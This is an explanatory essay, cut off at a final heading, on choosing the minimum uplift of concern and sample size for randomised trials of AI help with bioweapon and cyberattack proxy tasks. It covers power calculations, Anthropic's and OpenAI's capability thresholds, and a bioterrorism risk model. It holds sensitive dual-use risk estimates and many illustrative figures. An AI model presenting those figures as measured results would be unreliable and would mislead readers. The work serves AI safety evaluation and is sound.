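# Choosing a minimum uplift of concern to size AI misuse trials

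## Why the size of an uplift trial depends on a chosen effect

A misuse uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model helps people with a task that stands in for part of a harmful project, such as one stage of making a biological weapon or of breaking into a computer network. Researchers randomly split participants into two groups, give one group the model, and compare how well the groups perform. Uplift is the improvement the model causes beyond what people could do with their other tools. Developers and governments use these trials when deciding whether a model can be released as it is or needs stronger safeguards first.

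The number of people a trial needs depends above all on the smallest uplift its planners want to be able to detect. A trial designed to detect a tripling of the success rate can be fairly small, while one designed to detect a gain of a few percentage points can need thousands of people. Developers write their capability thresholds (the descriptions of model ability at which they require stronger safeguards) in phrases like "meaningful uplift" rather than numbers, so someone has to choose the smallest uplift the trial should detect.

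### The design in outline

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running studies of harmful or benign uplift. The interviews covered 16 studies. Seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse, and all but one were randomised trials with at least two arms (groups). The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

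Uplift trials assign the model at random because people differ widely in skill, motivation and experience with chatbots. This tends to even out those differences between the groups, so a gap in results too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the model caused it.

The control group in an uplift trial also has some form of help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices (people with little training in the field) who had language models with novices who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial with the same two arms. Other studies let the controls use different software or consult human experts. An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what help the controls had.

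It is also hard to keep the control group from using the model. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect far more cheating than in a drug trial, where a patient in the control group probably can't get the drug. A control participant with an internet connection can open a chatbot in another tab, and each one who does shrinks the gap between groups that the researchers hope to measure.

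Researchers cannot ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they give students or professionals, rather than attackers, a task that is a safe proxy for one part of it. Interviewees also warned that finding no uplift along one pathway does not rule out uplift along others, a limitation that recruiting more participants does not address.

A trial records each participant's outcome either as a score or as success or failure. If it records success or failure, the control success rate is the share of participants without the model who complete the task. Two measures describe the uplift. The risk difference is the success rate with the model minus the control success rate, and the risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the control success rate. The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often death or illness. Suppose 10% succeed without the model and 30% succeed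 with it. The risk difference is 20 percentage points and the risk ratio is 3. An increase from 1% to 3% also gives a ratio of 3, but the difference is only 2 points, so a ratio is of little use for planning without the control success rate.

### False alarms, misses and intervals

Even a well-run trial can give the wrong result by chance, depending on who is assigned to each group and how they happen to perform. A false alarm (type I error) is concluding that there is uplift when there is none. A miss (type II error) is failing to find a concerning uplift that exists. Power is the probability that a trial finds an uplift of the target size if there is one, so a trial with 90% power has a 10% chance of missing an uplift of that size.

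Medical trials typically accept a 5% false-alarm rate and aim for 80% or 90% power. Cook (2019), in a report on sample sizes for medical trials, concedes that the choice of power level is arbitrary. Medical trials also usually use a two-sided test, which checks for harm as well as benefit and splits the 5% between them. A misuse trial is mostly meant to test whether the model helps, so a one-sided test, which puts the whole 5% in that direction, suits the question and needs fewer people.

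A confidence interval shows how large the uplift might be, as well as whether there is likely to be any. Researchers compute this range by a method that, over many repeated trials, captures the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. Zhang and colleagues found novices with language models 4.16 times more accurate than the controls, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This ratio compares accuracy across sets of tasks rather than the share of people who finish one task, but readers can interpret it the same way. A ratio of 1 would mean no uplift, and the whole interval is well above 1, so the result is unlikely to be a false alarm. The size of the effect is less certain. Someone concerned only about a gain of at least fivefold (an illustrative threshold) could not tell from this interval whether the models had reached it.

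*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested a laboratory protocol on volunteers, found that it had "low resolving power", and concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It recommends instead collecting several measurements of success along the task, together with an account of how each person used the model. This detail is useful because a developer who knows how novices react to their errors has a better idea of which answers the model should refuse. But the developer still has to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, and two small groups can differ by luck however carefully they are observed. The paper's argument supports measuring more about each participant, but it doesn't justify leaving the chance of missing a real effect uncalculated.

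### Concern, expectation and detection

Planners regularly confuse three quantities. The minimum uplift of concern is the smallest uplift that would change a decision about safeguards or release, and it comes from a judgement about harm. The expected uplift is what the designers predict from pilots or forecasts, whether or not an uplift of that size matters. The minimum detectable uplift is the smallest true uplift that a trial of a given size would find with the stated power. It is a property of the trial and does not measure danger.

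The target difference is the number planners enter in the sample-size calculation. It could be any of the three, and much of the trouble comes from planners not saying which one they used.

Medical researchers have argued for decades over which effect a trial should be sized to detect. Their counterpart to the minimum uplift of concern is the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest difference in an outcome that someone with a stake in it, such as a patient or a doctor, would judge important. In *Statistical primer*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) say that the statistician cannot decide this value, because it has to come from clinical considerations. A few lines later they suggest opening the discussion by asking investigators what results they expect or hope to see, which is a question about the expected effect, not the smallest important one. A team planning an uplift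 trial against a release date could confuse the two in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, a trial of two ways of doing heart bypass surgery, the investigators used the expected effect. After a review of earlier studies, they expected mortality of 25% in one arm and 20% in the other, and they sized the trial at 2,928 patients to detect that gap.

The main guidance on the subject is DELTA2, which the United Kingdom's medical research funders commissioned and which drew on literature reviews, a two-round survey of specialists and a two-day workshop. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) describes two grounds for a target: the difference is important to somebody with a stake in the result, or it is realistic given the evidence. It reports an argument that a target should always be both, and calls this "particularly apt" for a definitive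 trial, the kind meant to settle a question. This is a little softer than requiring both, which DELTA2 is often cited as doing. It is firm, however, that the target for a definitive trial should be important to at least one key group. Cook's longer report of the same guidance adds that data from earlier studies cannot by themselves show whether a difference is important. A pilot that finds a 20-point uplift therefore does not show that 20 points is the level to worry about.

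The target effect in a misuse trial should be important, just as in a drug trial, but the requirement that it be realistic applies less well. A drug trial that targets a benefit nobody believes in will almost certainly disappoint and waste its patients' time. A misuse trial that targets an uplift nobody expects may find no sign of uplift, but the developer would be glad to know that, provided the trial was large enough for the result to be meaningful.

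DELTA2 also lets planners set the target difference above the smallest important difference when a larger one is realistic. This looks dangerous for a misuse trial. If a drug trial misses a modest benefit, patients still have their existing treatment, whereas if a misuse trial misses a modest but concerning uplift, a developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. It is safer to set the target difference at the minimum uplift of concern, even when pilot results suggest a larger uplift.

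### From a target to a number of people

Hickey and colleagues give the standard formula for comparing two success rates. It treats the results as roughly bell-shaped (the "normal approximation") and assumes two groups of equal size. In its one-sided form it reads:

$$n = \frac{\left[\,z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}\;+\;z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_C(1-p_C)+p_M(1-p_M)}\,\right]^2}{(p_M-p_C)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, *p*<sub>C</sub> is the control success rate, *p*<sub>M</sub> is the success rate with the model, and *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The false-alarm rate is α, and the chance of a miss is β. The two *z* values convert α and β into distances on the bell curve. They are 1.645 for a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and 1.282 for 90% power. A two-sided test uses *z*<sub>1−α/2</sub> instead of *z*<sub>1−α</sub> (*Design and analysis of factorial clinical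 trials*), so 1.645 becomes 1.96.

The first square root measures how much results would vary if the model made no difference and everyone succeeded at the average rate. The second measures how much they would vary if the uplift were real. The denominator is the square of the target risk difference.

For example, suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, and the trial has a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. The average success rate is 20%, so the first term is 1.645 × √0.32, or 0.931. The second is 1.282 × √0.30, or 0.702. Their sum is 1.633, and its square is 2.67. Dividing that by 0.20², the squared difference in success rates, gives 66.6, so the trial needs 67 people per group, or 134 in all. A two-sided 5% test would require 82 per group.

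With those 67 people, luck alone would typically push the two success rates about 7 points apart if the model did nothing, so the researchers declare uplift only when the observed gap exceeds 1.645 times that, or roughly 11 points. If the true uplift is 20 points, the observed gap will still fall below this threshold about one time in ten, which is the 10% chance of a miss.

If the uplift that matters is smaller, such as a rise from 10% to 20%, the formula gives 217 people per group with the same test, error rates and approximation. Halving the difference again, to a rise from 10% to 15%, increases that to 748.

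Halving the difference a trial is designed to detect roughly quadruples the sample it needs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Cook and colleagues state this rule for outcomes on a continuous scale, where it holds almost exactly. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* reports that, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, a trial comparing scores needs 63 people per group to find a difference of half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far individual scores spread) and 393 to find a fifth of one. For success rates, the multiplier can be further from four. Here the sample rises from 67 to 217, a factor of 3.2, because results vary less in a group that succeeds 20% of the time than in one that succeeds 30% of the time. The variance in the formula's numerator therefore shrinks a little along with the squared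 difference in its denominator.

A trial sized for the uplift its planners expect may be too small to reliably detect the smallest uplift that would concern them. Suppose a pilot suggests 30% success with the model, so the planners recruit 67 people per group, even though a rise to 20% would be enough to change their decision. If the true rate is 20%, the same approximation gives them about a 49% chance of detecting the uplift.

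A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because the test only checks whether the uplift is above zero. If 7 of 67 people succeed without the model and 15 of 67 succeed with it, the 12-point gap passes the one-sided 5% test. The matching 90% confidence interval, again by the normal approximation, runs from about 2 points to about 22, so the result fits both an uplift that nobody would act on and one twice the size of a 10-point level of concern. With thousands of participants, a trial can also firmly detect an uplift too small to matter. Cook and colleagues therefore tell readers to look at the interval and ask what size of difference it rules out. For a misuse trial, that means setting a rule-out margin in advance. The trial counts as reassuring only if the upper confidence limit on the uplift is below that margin.

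Planners can also run the formula backwards, starting from the number of people they can afford. The median study in the interviews had 110 participants. With two equal groups of 55, a 10% control success rate, a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, the minimum detectable uplift is about 22 points, a rise from 10% to a little over 32%. Cook considers this calculation useful before a trial but uninformative afterwards, and notes that an oddly exact target, such as 16.98 points, next to a round number of participants is a sign of it in published work. The approach is sound as long as planners then compare the result with the minimum uplift of concern. If they would act on 10 points but can detect only 22, they need more people or a more sensitive outcome. Without either, a finding of "no significant uplift" should not reassure anybody.

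## What developers' thresholds say and leave out

A developer's capability thresholds are a natural place to start when choosing the minimum uplift of concern, because they mark the point at which safeguards have to change. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns people with little training making known weapons, and the higher one mainly concerns experts making new ones. Both companies describe the people and the harm in some detail, but neither gives a number for the uplift.

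### The current wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 in its model reports, covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background.

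The higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons. A model reaches it when it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could then use the model to do, from start to finish, work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes, and the "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" refers, for example, to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The harm is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

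Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance is help they would not otherwise have had, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model at this level needs strong safeguards before release.

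A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a biological threat without human involvement once connected to equipment. At that level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, much of which goes back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A team that designs a trial around the High threshold should therefore record which version it used.

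The table splits each threshold into the parts that a trial needs.

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Task | Size of gain | Severity of harm | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | None in the policy | Make or obtain a non-novel weapon, and use it | "Significantly help" | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Baseline and size of gain; severity is loose |
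| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 | Develop and use a novel weapon, from start to finish | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | How often the team must succeed |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Create a known threat | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Size of gain |
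| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model alone | None in the threshold itself | Develop a novel threat, or produce one without human involvement | "Enable" | Could cause millions of deaths | Baseline and size of gain |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for the view that there is more agreement on capability thresholds in chemistry and biology than in many other areas. The table supports this for actors, since both companies separate novices from experts, but they agree less on baselines and tasks. They describe the size of the gain in different words, and neither gives a figure for it.

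### What each part settles in a trial

The actor named in a threshold determines whom researchers recruit, so small differences in wording matter. A physics graduate would qualify as Anthropic's novice, who needs a basic technical background, but might not qualify as OpenAI's, who needs a basic *relevant* one. Biology graduates will probably succeed more often without the model than physics graduates will, and the sample-size formula depends on this control success rate.

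CB-2's actor is a team, which also affects sample size, because people who work together do not produce independent results. If researchers put 40 experts into teams of four, they have only ten results to compare, five in each arm. They could test experts individually instead, but then they would have to argue that help to an individual predicts help to a team.

The task named in a threshold determines which outcome researchers record. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold includes obtaining and using a weapon, while OpenAI's High threshold stops at creating one. A trial uses a safe proxy for one stage, so a threshold that covers more stages gives researchers more proxies to choose from but leaves more of the threat untested whichever one they pick. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it isn't clear which capability the High threshold is about, which makes it hard to decide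 what would count as success in a trial.

The verb in a threshold matters as much as the list of stages. If the model has to "enable" novices to create something, the obvious outcome to measure is whether they finish, but if it only has to "help" them, finishing sooner or making fewer mistakes might count too.

Severity affects the design even though it isn't in the formula, because the more harm a miss would do, the smaller the uplift that should worry the developer. The companies' definitions of severity differ widely. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, but the company has a separate definition for regulatory purposes that includes more than 50 deaths in one incident. Other things being equal, a planner who uses the COVID-19 standard from CB-2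 should be concerned by a much smaller uplift than one who has 50 deaths in mind.

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the gain it is meant to detect, which is where planners have the least guidance. In the previous section's illustrative example, 10% of the control group succeeds. A planner could reasonably read "significantly help" as tripling that rate to 30% or as raising it to 15%. With a one-sided 5% test, 90% power and the normal approximation, the trial needs 67 people per group under the first reading and 748 under the second.

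Another problem with "significantly" is that it has a technical meaning in statistics. A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, whether or not the uplift is large enough to matter. A developer who goes from "we found no significant uplift" to "the model does not significantly help" has switched from the statistical meaning to the ordinary one.

### Anthropic's literal reading

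Anthropic encountered the problem with "significantly" in April 2026, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. A system card is the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. At the time, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered models able to "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing.

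Anthropic conceded that under "a very literal reading" of this text, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help, because they made people more productive in general. It argued that the threshold was meant for a step-change in what threat actors could do, like the one continuous access to a world-leading expert would bring, rather than for general productivity gains. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold on that interpretation.

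I think this is a sensible correction. Suppose a model lets a scientist finish a literature review in two days instead of five. Most people would call that significant help, but the scientist's team may still be unable to do anything it couldn't do before. If a threshold counted time saved on routine work, nearly every useful model would cross it, and the developer couldn't use it to identify the dangerous ones.

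The expert comparison mostly specifies the kind of outcome, though, and not the size of the gain, because how much a world-leading expert helps depends on the team and the task. Continuous access to such an expert might raise a team's chance of success from 5% to 25% on one task and from 5% to 10% on another (again, illustrative figures). The first gain is four times the second, so a trial sized to detect the first could easily miss the second.

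Researchers could in principle measure the standard directly by adding a third group that works with a human specialist instead of the model, but this is hard to do when the specialists number in the hundreds worldwide. Anthropic relied largely on judgement. It asked experts to compare the model with sources and people of differing calibre, and it compared the model with top performers in the US labour market on a biological design task. It also ran an uplift trial with biology PhD graduates.

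Seven weeks later, on 26 May, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", adding the wording about substituting for scarce specialists. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the change as clarifying what it had always meant, and argues that its earlier reasons for finding models below the threshold still hold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of company documents, reproduces the passage.

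The change did more than clarify the threshold; it broadened it in one respect and narrowed it in another. The old text required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the current one includes damage comparable to it, so a wider range of weapons now counts. Comparing only the adverbs would miss this change. But a model now has to replace a rare specialist, which is a more demanding test than giving significant help.

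### The baseline year

In the same system card, Anthropic stated that it measured uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. OpenAI's baseline year, 2021, was before the release of ChatGPT. The choice of baseline year can change a trial's result even when the model and the participants stay the same.

The figures below are illustrative. In each row, 30% of participants succeed with the new model, and only the control group's tools differ. The last column is the number of people needed to detect a 15-point uplift with 90% power, using a one-sided 5% test, equal groups and the normal approximation.

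| Control group's tools | Control success rate | Risk difference | Risk ratio | People per group to detect 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those of 2021 | 5% | 25 points | 6 | 82 |
| Those of 2023 | 10% | 20 points | 3 | 109 |
| Today's, including other AI models | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 | 150 |

If the minimum uplift of concern is 15 points, the model's uplift is above it when measured against either of the older baselines and below it when measured against the current one. A baseline that brings the control success rate closer to 50% also means the trial needs more people to detect the same 15 points, because results vary more from person to person.

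Keeping the baseline year fixed lets researchers detect uplift that builds up gradually. For example, if each of five successive releases added 4 points to the success rate, researchers who compared each model only with its predecessor would never see an uplift of 15 points, although the total would be 20. A fixed baseline also suits the question of whether AI models as a group now require safeguards that nobody needed in 2021.

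A fixed baseline is less helpful for deciding whether to release one particular model. If attackers can already use several models of similar ability, the uplift over 2023 tools may be large while the effect of adding one more model is close to zero. A developer may reasonably want both figures. But it should choose the baseline before seeing the results, and it should not compare uplift over today's tools with a threshold that Anthropic or OpenAI defined against older tools.

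An old baseline is also hard to recreate. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and many participants have had years of practice with chatbots. A control group limited to the internet, like the one in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, therefore only approximates 2021 conditions. To reproduce 2023 conditions, researchers would have to give the control group a model from that year, and they would still be recruiting people who had learned to use later models. Most of these problems raise the control group's success rate, so the trial would underestimate the uplift the threshold refers to, which is more dangerous in a misuse trial than overestimating it.

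### Whether to state the size at all

Anthropic stopped tying decisions to prespecified evaluations when it revised its policy in October 2024. It said these evaluations could miss new risks or be too cautious compared with the real threshold of concern, and that its best tests were changing often. In the current version, Anthropic writes that it still can't give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

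Another reason is that the evidence varies. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview drew on automated tests and expert probing of the model as well as trials. A figure such as 15 percentage points can be interpreted for one task with one group of participants, but it can't be applied to a multiple-choice test or an expert's written opinion. Even within trials, a 15-point uplift on an easy task may imply something quite different about an attack than the same uplift on a very hard one.

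A number in a policy could also give false precision, making the policy look more scientific than the reasoning behind it. Anthropic points out that how measured uplift translates into real-world risk depends on practical laboratory skill and other factors that are hard to quantify.

Anthropic's experience with another threshold gives some support to this worry. For models that automate AI research, it chose a numerical threshold of a doubling in the rate of AI progress. It had to revise the definition in April and again in July, and now says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But I think the number was still useful, because readers could spot that it had two possible meanings and Anthropic could say publicly which one it intended, whereas nobody can do this with "significantly".

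The main objection to a vague threshold is that the developer can move it after seeing the result, perhaps without noticing. The CB-2 revision shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell. To its credit, Anthropic was open about the literal reading and said in advance that it would probably change the text. But it settled on the interpretation in the same report in which it found the model below the threshold. If the earlier version had included a minimum gain in a specified outcome, anyone could have checked whether the new version was stricter or looser.

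McCaslin and colleagues propose a partial remedy in a standard developed in consultation with 23 experts. They ask developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. The standard was written for automated benchmarks, but the requests make just as much sense for an uplift trial. Anthropic has moved somewhat the other way, saying it now puts less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on its overall assessment of risk.

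A vague threshold matters little when the developer is willing to assume that the model has crossed it. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview reached CB-1, but applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. Another novice trial would be unlikely to change that decision unless Anthropic wanted evidence for removing the safeguards. For CB-2, Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, so any vagueness in the threshold makes that conclusion less clear.

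The arguments for flexibility mostly apply to putting one permanent number in a company-wide policy. They are much weaker against a number in the plan for a single trial, where researchers have already chosen the participants, the baseline and the task. Researchers can choose a different number for the next trial if the evidence changes, provided they write it down before they see the results. Developers already have some experience with numerical thresholds, since Anthropic has worked with one of 2.8-fold uplift.

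## Turning a threshold into a number

A developer can replace "significantly help" with a number in four ways. It can work back from the extra harm it would tolerate, compare the model with a kind of help whose value people already know, ask decision-makers which result would change their minds, or set a level of performance that people using the model should not reach. Working back from harm is the only method that ties the number to real-world damage, but it also needs the most assumptions.

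### Working back from harm

The expected harm from one kind of attack is the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average damage from a success. If the model changes only the chance of success, the other two quantities cancel:

$$\frac{\text{harm with the model}}{\text{harm without it}}=\frac{A \times p_M \times D}{A \times p_C \times D}=\frac{p_M}{p_C}$$

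Here *A* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage, and *p*<sub>M</sub> and *p*<sub>C</sub> are the success rates with and without the model. Expected harm therefore rises by a factor equal to the risk ratio.

Someone first has to decide how large a rise in expected harm they would accept without stronger safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 1.5-fold and a pilot suggests that 10% of people succeed without the model. The success rate at the limit is then 15%, so the trial needs the 748 people per group calculated earlier (one-sided 5% test, 90% power, normal approximation).

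The calculation is attractive because it doesn't require estimates of the number of attempts or the damage, which are the hardest quantities to know. But the same ratio adds more deaths when the baseline is higher. A 1.5-fold rise adds 10 expected deaths a year to a threat that would otherwise cause 20, and 1,000 to one that would otherwise cause 2,000. A decision-maker who wants to set the threshold as a number of deaths therefore also needs an estimate of the baseline.

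### A model of lone-actor epidemics

Righetti (2025) made such an estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. He considers people who try to start an epidemic by recreating a known virus, either alone or in groups of up to five. He multiplies six quantities for each of three categories of people.

The table gives his central estimates, and the arrows show the changes he expects if AI systems pass two tests. The first is raising the share of science and engineering graduates who can do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. The second is enabling graduates to write attack plans that a government-appointed panel rates as satisfactory.

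| Quantity | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number of those who try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
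| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Share of the baseline risk (calculated from the rows above) | 74% | 19% | 6% |

(Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share "caught or stopped", but his text and arithmetic treat it as the share who succeed.)

Multiplying these central estimates gives a yearly epidemic risk of about 0.16% before the change and 1.14% after it. Righetti simulates the uncertainty in each input and gets 0.15% and 1.05%, a sevenfold rise. He puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year before and 14,000 after.

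Graduates become eleven times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, but that change alone would multiply the overall risk by only 2.9, because most of the baseline risk comes from biology PhDs. The rest of the sevenfold rise comes from the gains Righetti assumes for the other groups and from the extra attempts.

Planning a trial requires working backwards from the limit on total harm to the rise in success rate that would reach it. Suppose again that the limit is a 1.5-fold rise in total harm. If AI helps only the graduates, their laboratory success rate could rise 3.6-fold, from 1% to 3.6%, before total harm reached the limit. If graduates also make twice as many attempts, their success rate could rise only 1.8-fold. If AI doubles the success rate of PhDs, total harm rises 1.7-fold, which is above the limit, even if graduates gain nothing.

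In Righetti's model, about three quarters of the baseline risk comes from experts recreating known viruses, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds concern novices and their higher ones mainly concern novel weapons. His estimate depends heavily on the assumption that PhDs are ten times as likely as graduates to try, which he considers especially hard to pin down. His 90% range for PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million. Still, a developer that relies on this sort of model should not test only novices.

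His range for the baseline chance of an epidemic is just as wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% a year. Some of that uncertainty cancels out in the ratio because the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is the same before and after, but the uncertainty about who poses the risk remains.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) reviewed the estimates and gave their own. The experts' median estimates had the chance of an epidemic rising from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, but expected deaths rising only from 5,000 to 7,000. A 10-point gain would therefore be far over a 1.5-fold limit on expected deaths by Righetti's estimates, but just under it by the experts', at 1.4-fold. That ratio is crude because it divides one median by another.

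A planner can also start from an absolute limit on harm. On Righetti's baseline of 2,000 deaths, a 1.5-fold limit allows 1,000 more expected deaths a year. If officials would accept 2,000 more (again illustrative), the limit becomes twofold, the target moves from 15% to 20%, and the trial shrinks from 748 to 217 people per group. Righetti compares his own result of 12,000 added deaths, which he values at about $100 billion, with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The two don't match exactly, because his yearly figure averages many years with no epidemic and a few with a terrible one, while OpenAI's definition of thousands of deaths seems to describe a single outcome.

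### Does one step's ratio carry through?

The simple calculation assumes that the ratio measured on one task applies to the whole pathway and that the number of attempts stays fixed. Either assumption could be wrong, in either direction. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the 1.5-fold limit on total harm and the 10% control success rate. All figures are illustrative and use a one-sided 5% test, 90% power, equal groups and the normal approximation.

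| Assumption about the rest of the pathway | Allowed risk ratio on the tested task | Target success rate | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1.5 | 15% | 748 |
| Attempts rise with success, at the rate Righetti assumes | 1.37 | 13.7% | about 1,300 |
| Attempts rise by a quarter | 1.2 | 12% | 4,191 |
| The model helps equally with three steps | 1.14 | 11.4% | about 7,800 |
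| Half the risk comes from people the model doesn't help | 2 | 20% | 217 |
| The extra people who pass are 40% as likely to finish later steps | 2.25 | 22.5% | 148 |

More people could attempt the project if it looks easier. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. He assumes that an elevenfold gain in graduates' success would double their attempts. The second row applies the same relationship to smaller gains, by treating the number of attempts as a fixed power of the success ratio. If attempts doubled for another reason, such as publicity about AI and biological weapons, harm would pass the 1.5-fold limit with no uplift. An uplift trial can't detect a rise in attempts, because the researchers decide how many people attempt the task.

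A model that helps with one step probably helps with others too. Each of three 1.14-fold gains could look trivial by itself, but together they multiply to about 1.5-fold. Researchers could avoid missing the combined gain by testing a longer part of the pathway as one task. This also requires fewer people, because the larger gain is easier to detect.

The last row of the table comes from a problem that reviewers raised with an early draft of Righetti's report. People who get through a hard laboratory stage unaided are often unusually capable, so they tend to do well at later stages too. People who get through only because of the AI may be less capable. Suppose half of the first group would finish the later stages, but only a fifth of the second group would. If the AI raises the success rate in the laboratory from 10% to 15%, the overall success rate then rises from 5% to 6%, a ratio of 1.2.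 Righetti assumes that the AI's help with the later stages roughly makes up for this.

Persistence causes a similar difficulty. Righetti estimates that, of the people who would work for a month, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In a survey he draws on, the median respondent gave graduates a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months and 7% after a year. Combining the two, he finds that 85% of graduates' successes come from people who work for at least six months. A trial lasting a few weeks therefore measures a different success rate from the one in the risk model, and the ratio may also differ.

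This method gives a range of target sample sizes. Dropping from 90% to 80% power would cut the trial from 748 to 540 people per group, whereas changing the assumptions in the table moves that number between 148 and about 7,800. Planners should therefore spend more time on those assumptions than on the choice of power.

### Comparing the model with a known aid

People find it easier to picture a human tutor than a risk ratio. Researchers can add a third group that works with a tutor or specialist, measure its gain over the controls, and set the minimum uplift of concern at all or part of that gain. This suits a threshold like Anthropic's CB-2, which compares the model with a scarce expert.

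Suppose 10% of the control group and 40% of the tutored group complete the task, and decision-makers are worried by a model that gives half as much help as the tutor. The bar is then 15 percentage points, or a success rate of 25%. With the same test, error rates and approximation as before, the trial needs 109 people per group. (All the success rates are illustrative.)

The threshold is only as reliable as the measurement of the tutor's effect. If the tutor's 30-point gain was measured with 40 people per group, its 95% interval would run from about 12 to 48 points, so half of the gain could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Treating the threshold as exactly 15 points ignores that uncertainty. The choice of half is also a judgment, since a third of the gain or all of it sounds reasonable too.

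A tutor's value also varies between tasks, and a large gain on a harmless step may matter less than a small one on a step that stops most attackers. Comparing the threshold with a harm-based estimate partly checks for this. In Righetti's model, 1% of graduates and 20% of biology PhDs can do the laboratory work, so his 10-percentage-point threshold is about half the gap between them. This makes the threshold easier to picture, although some of the gap exists because people who take doctorates already differed from other graduates.

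Researchers sometimes use a statistical convention instead, such as half a standard deviation, the effect size behind the earlier figure of 63 people per group from health professions education. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, this convention gives a threshold of 10 points. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 10, it gives 5 points, even though the threat is the same.

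The convention gives equally odd results for success rates. A pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)), where *p* is the success rate. For a control rate of 10%, half a standard deviation is 15 percentage points, so the target is 25%, or 2.5 times the control rate. For a control rate of 1%, it is about 5 points, so the target is about 6%, or 6 times the control rate. A planner who follows the convention would therefore unintentionally accept a much larger proportional rise in harm on the harder task.

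### Asking which result would change the decision

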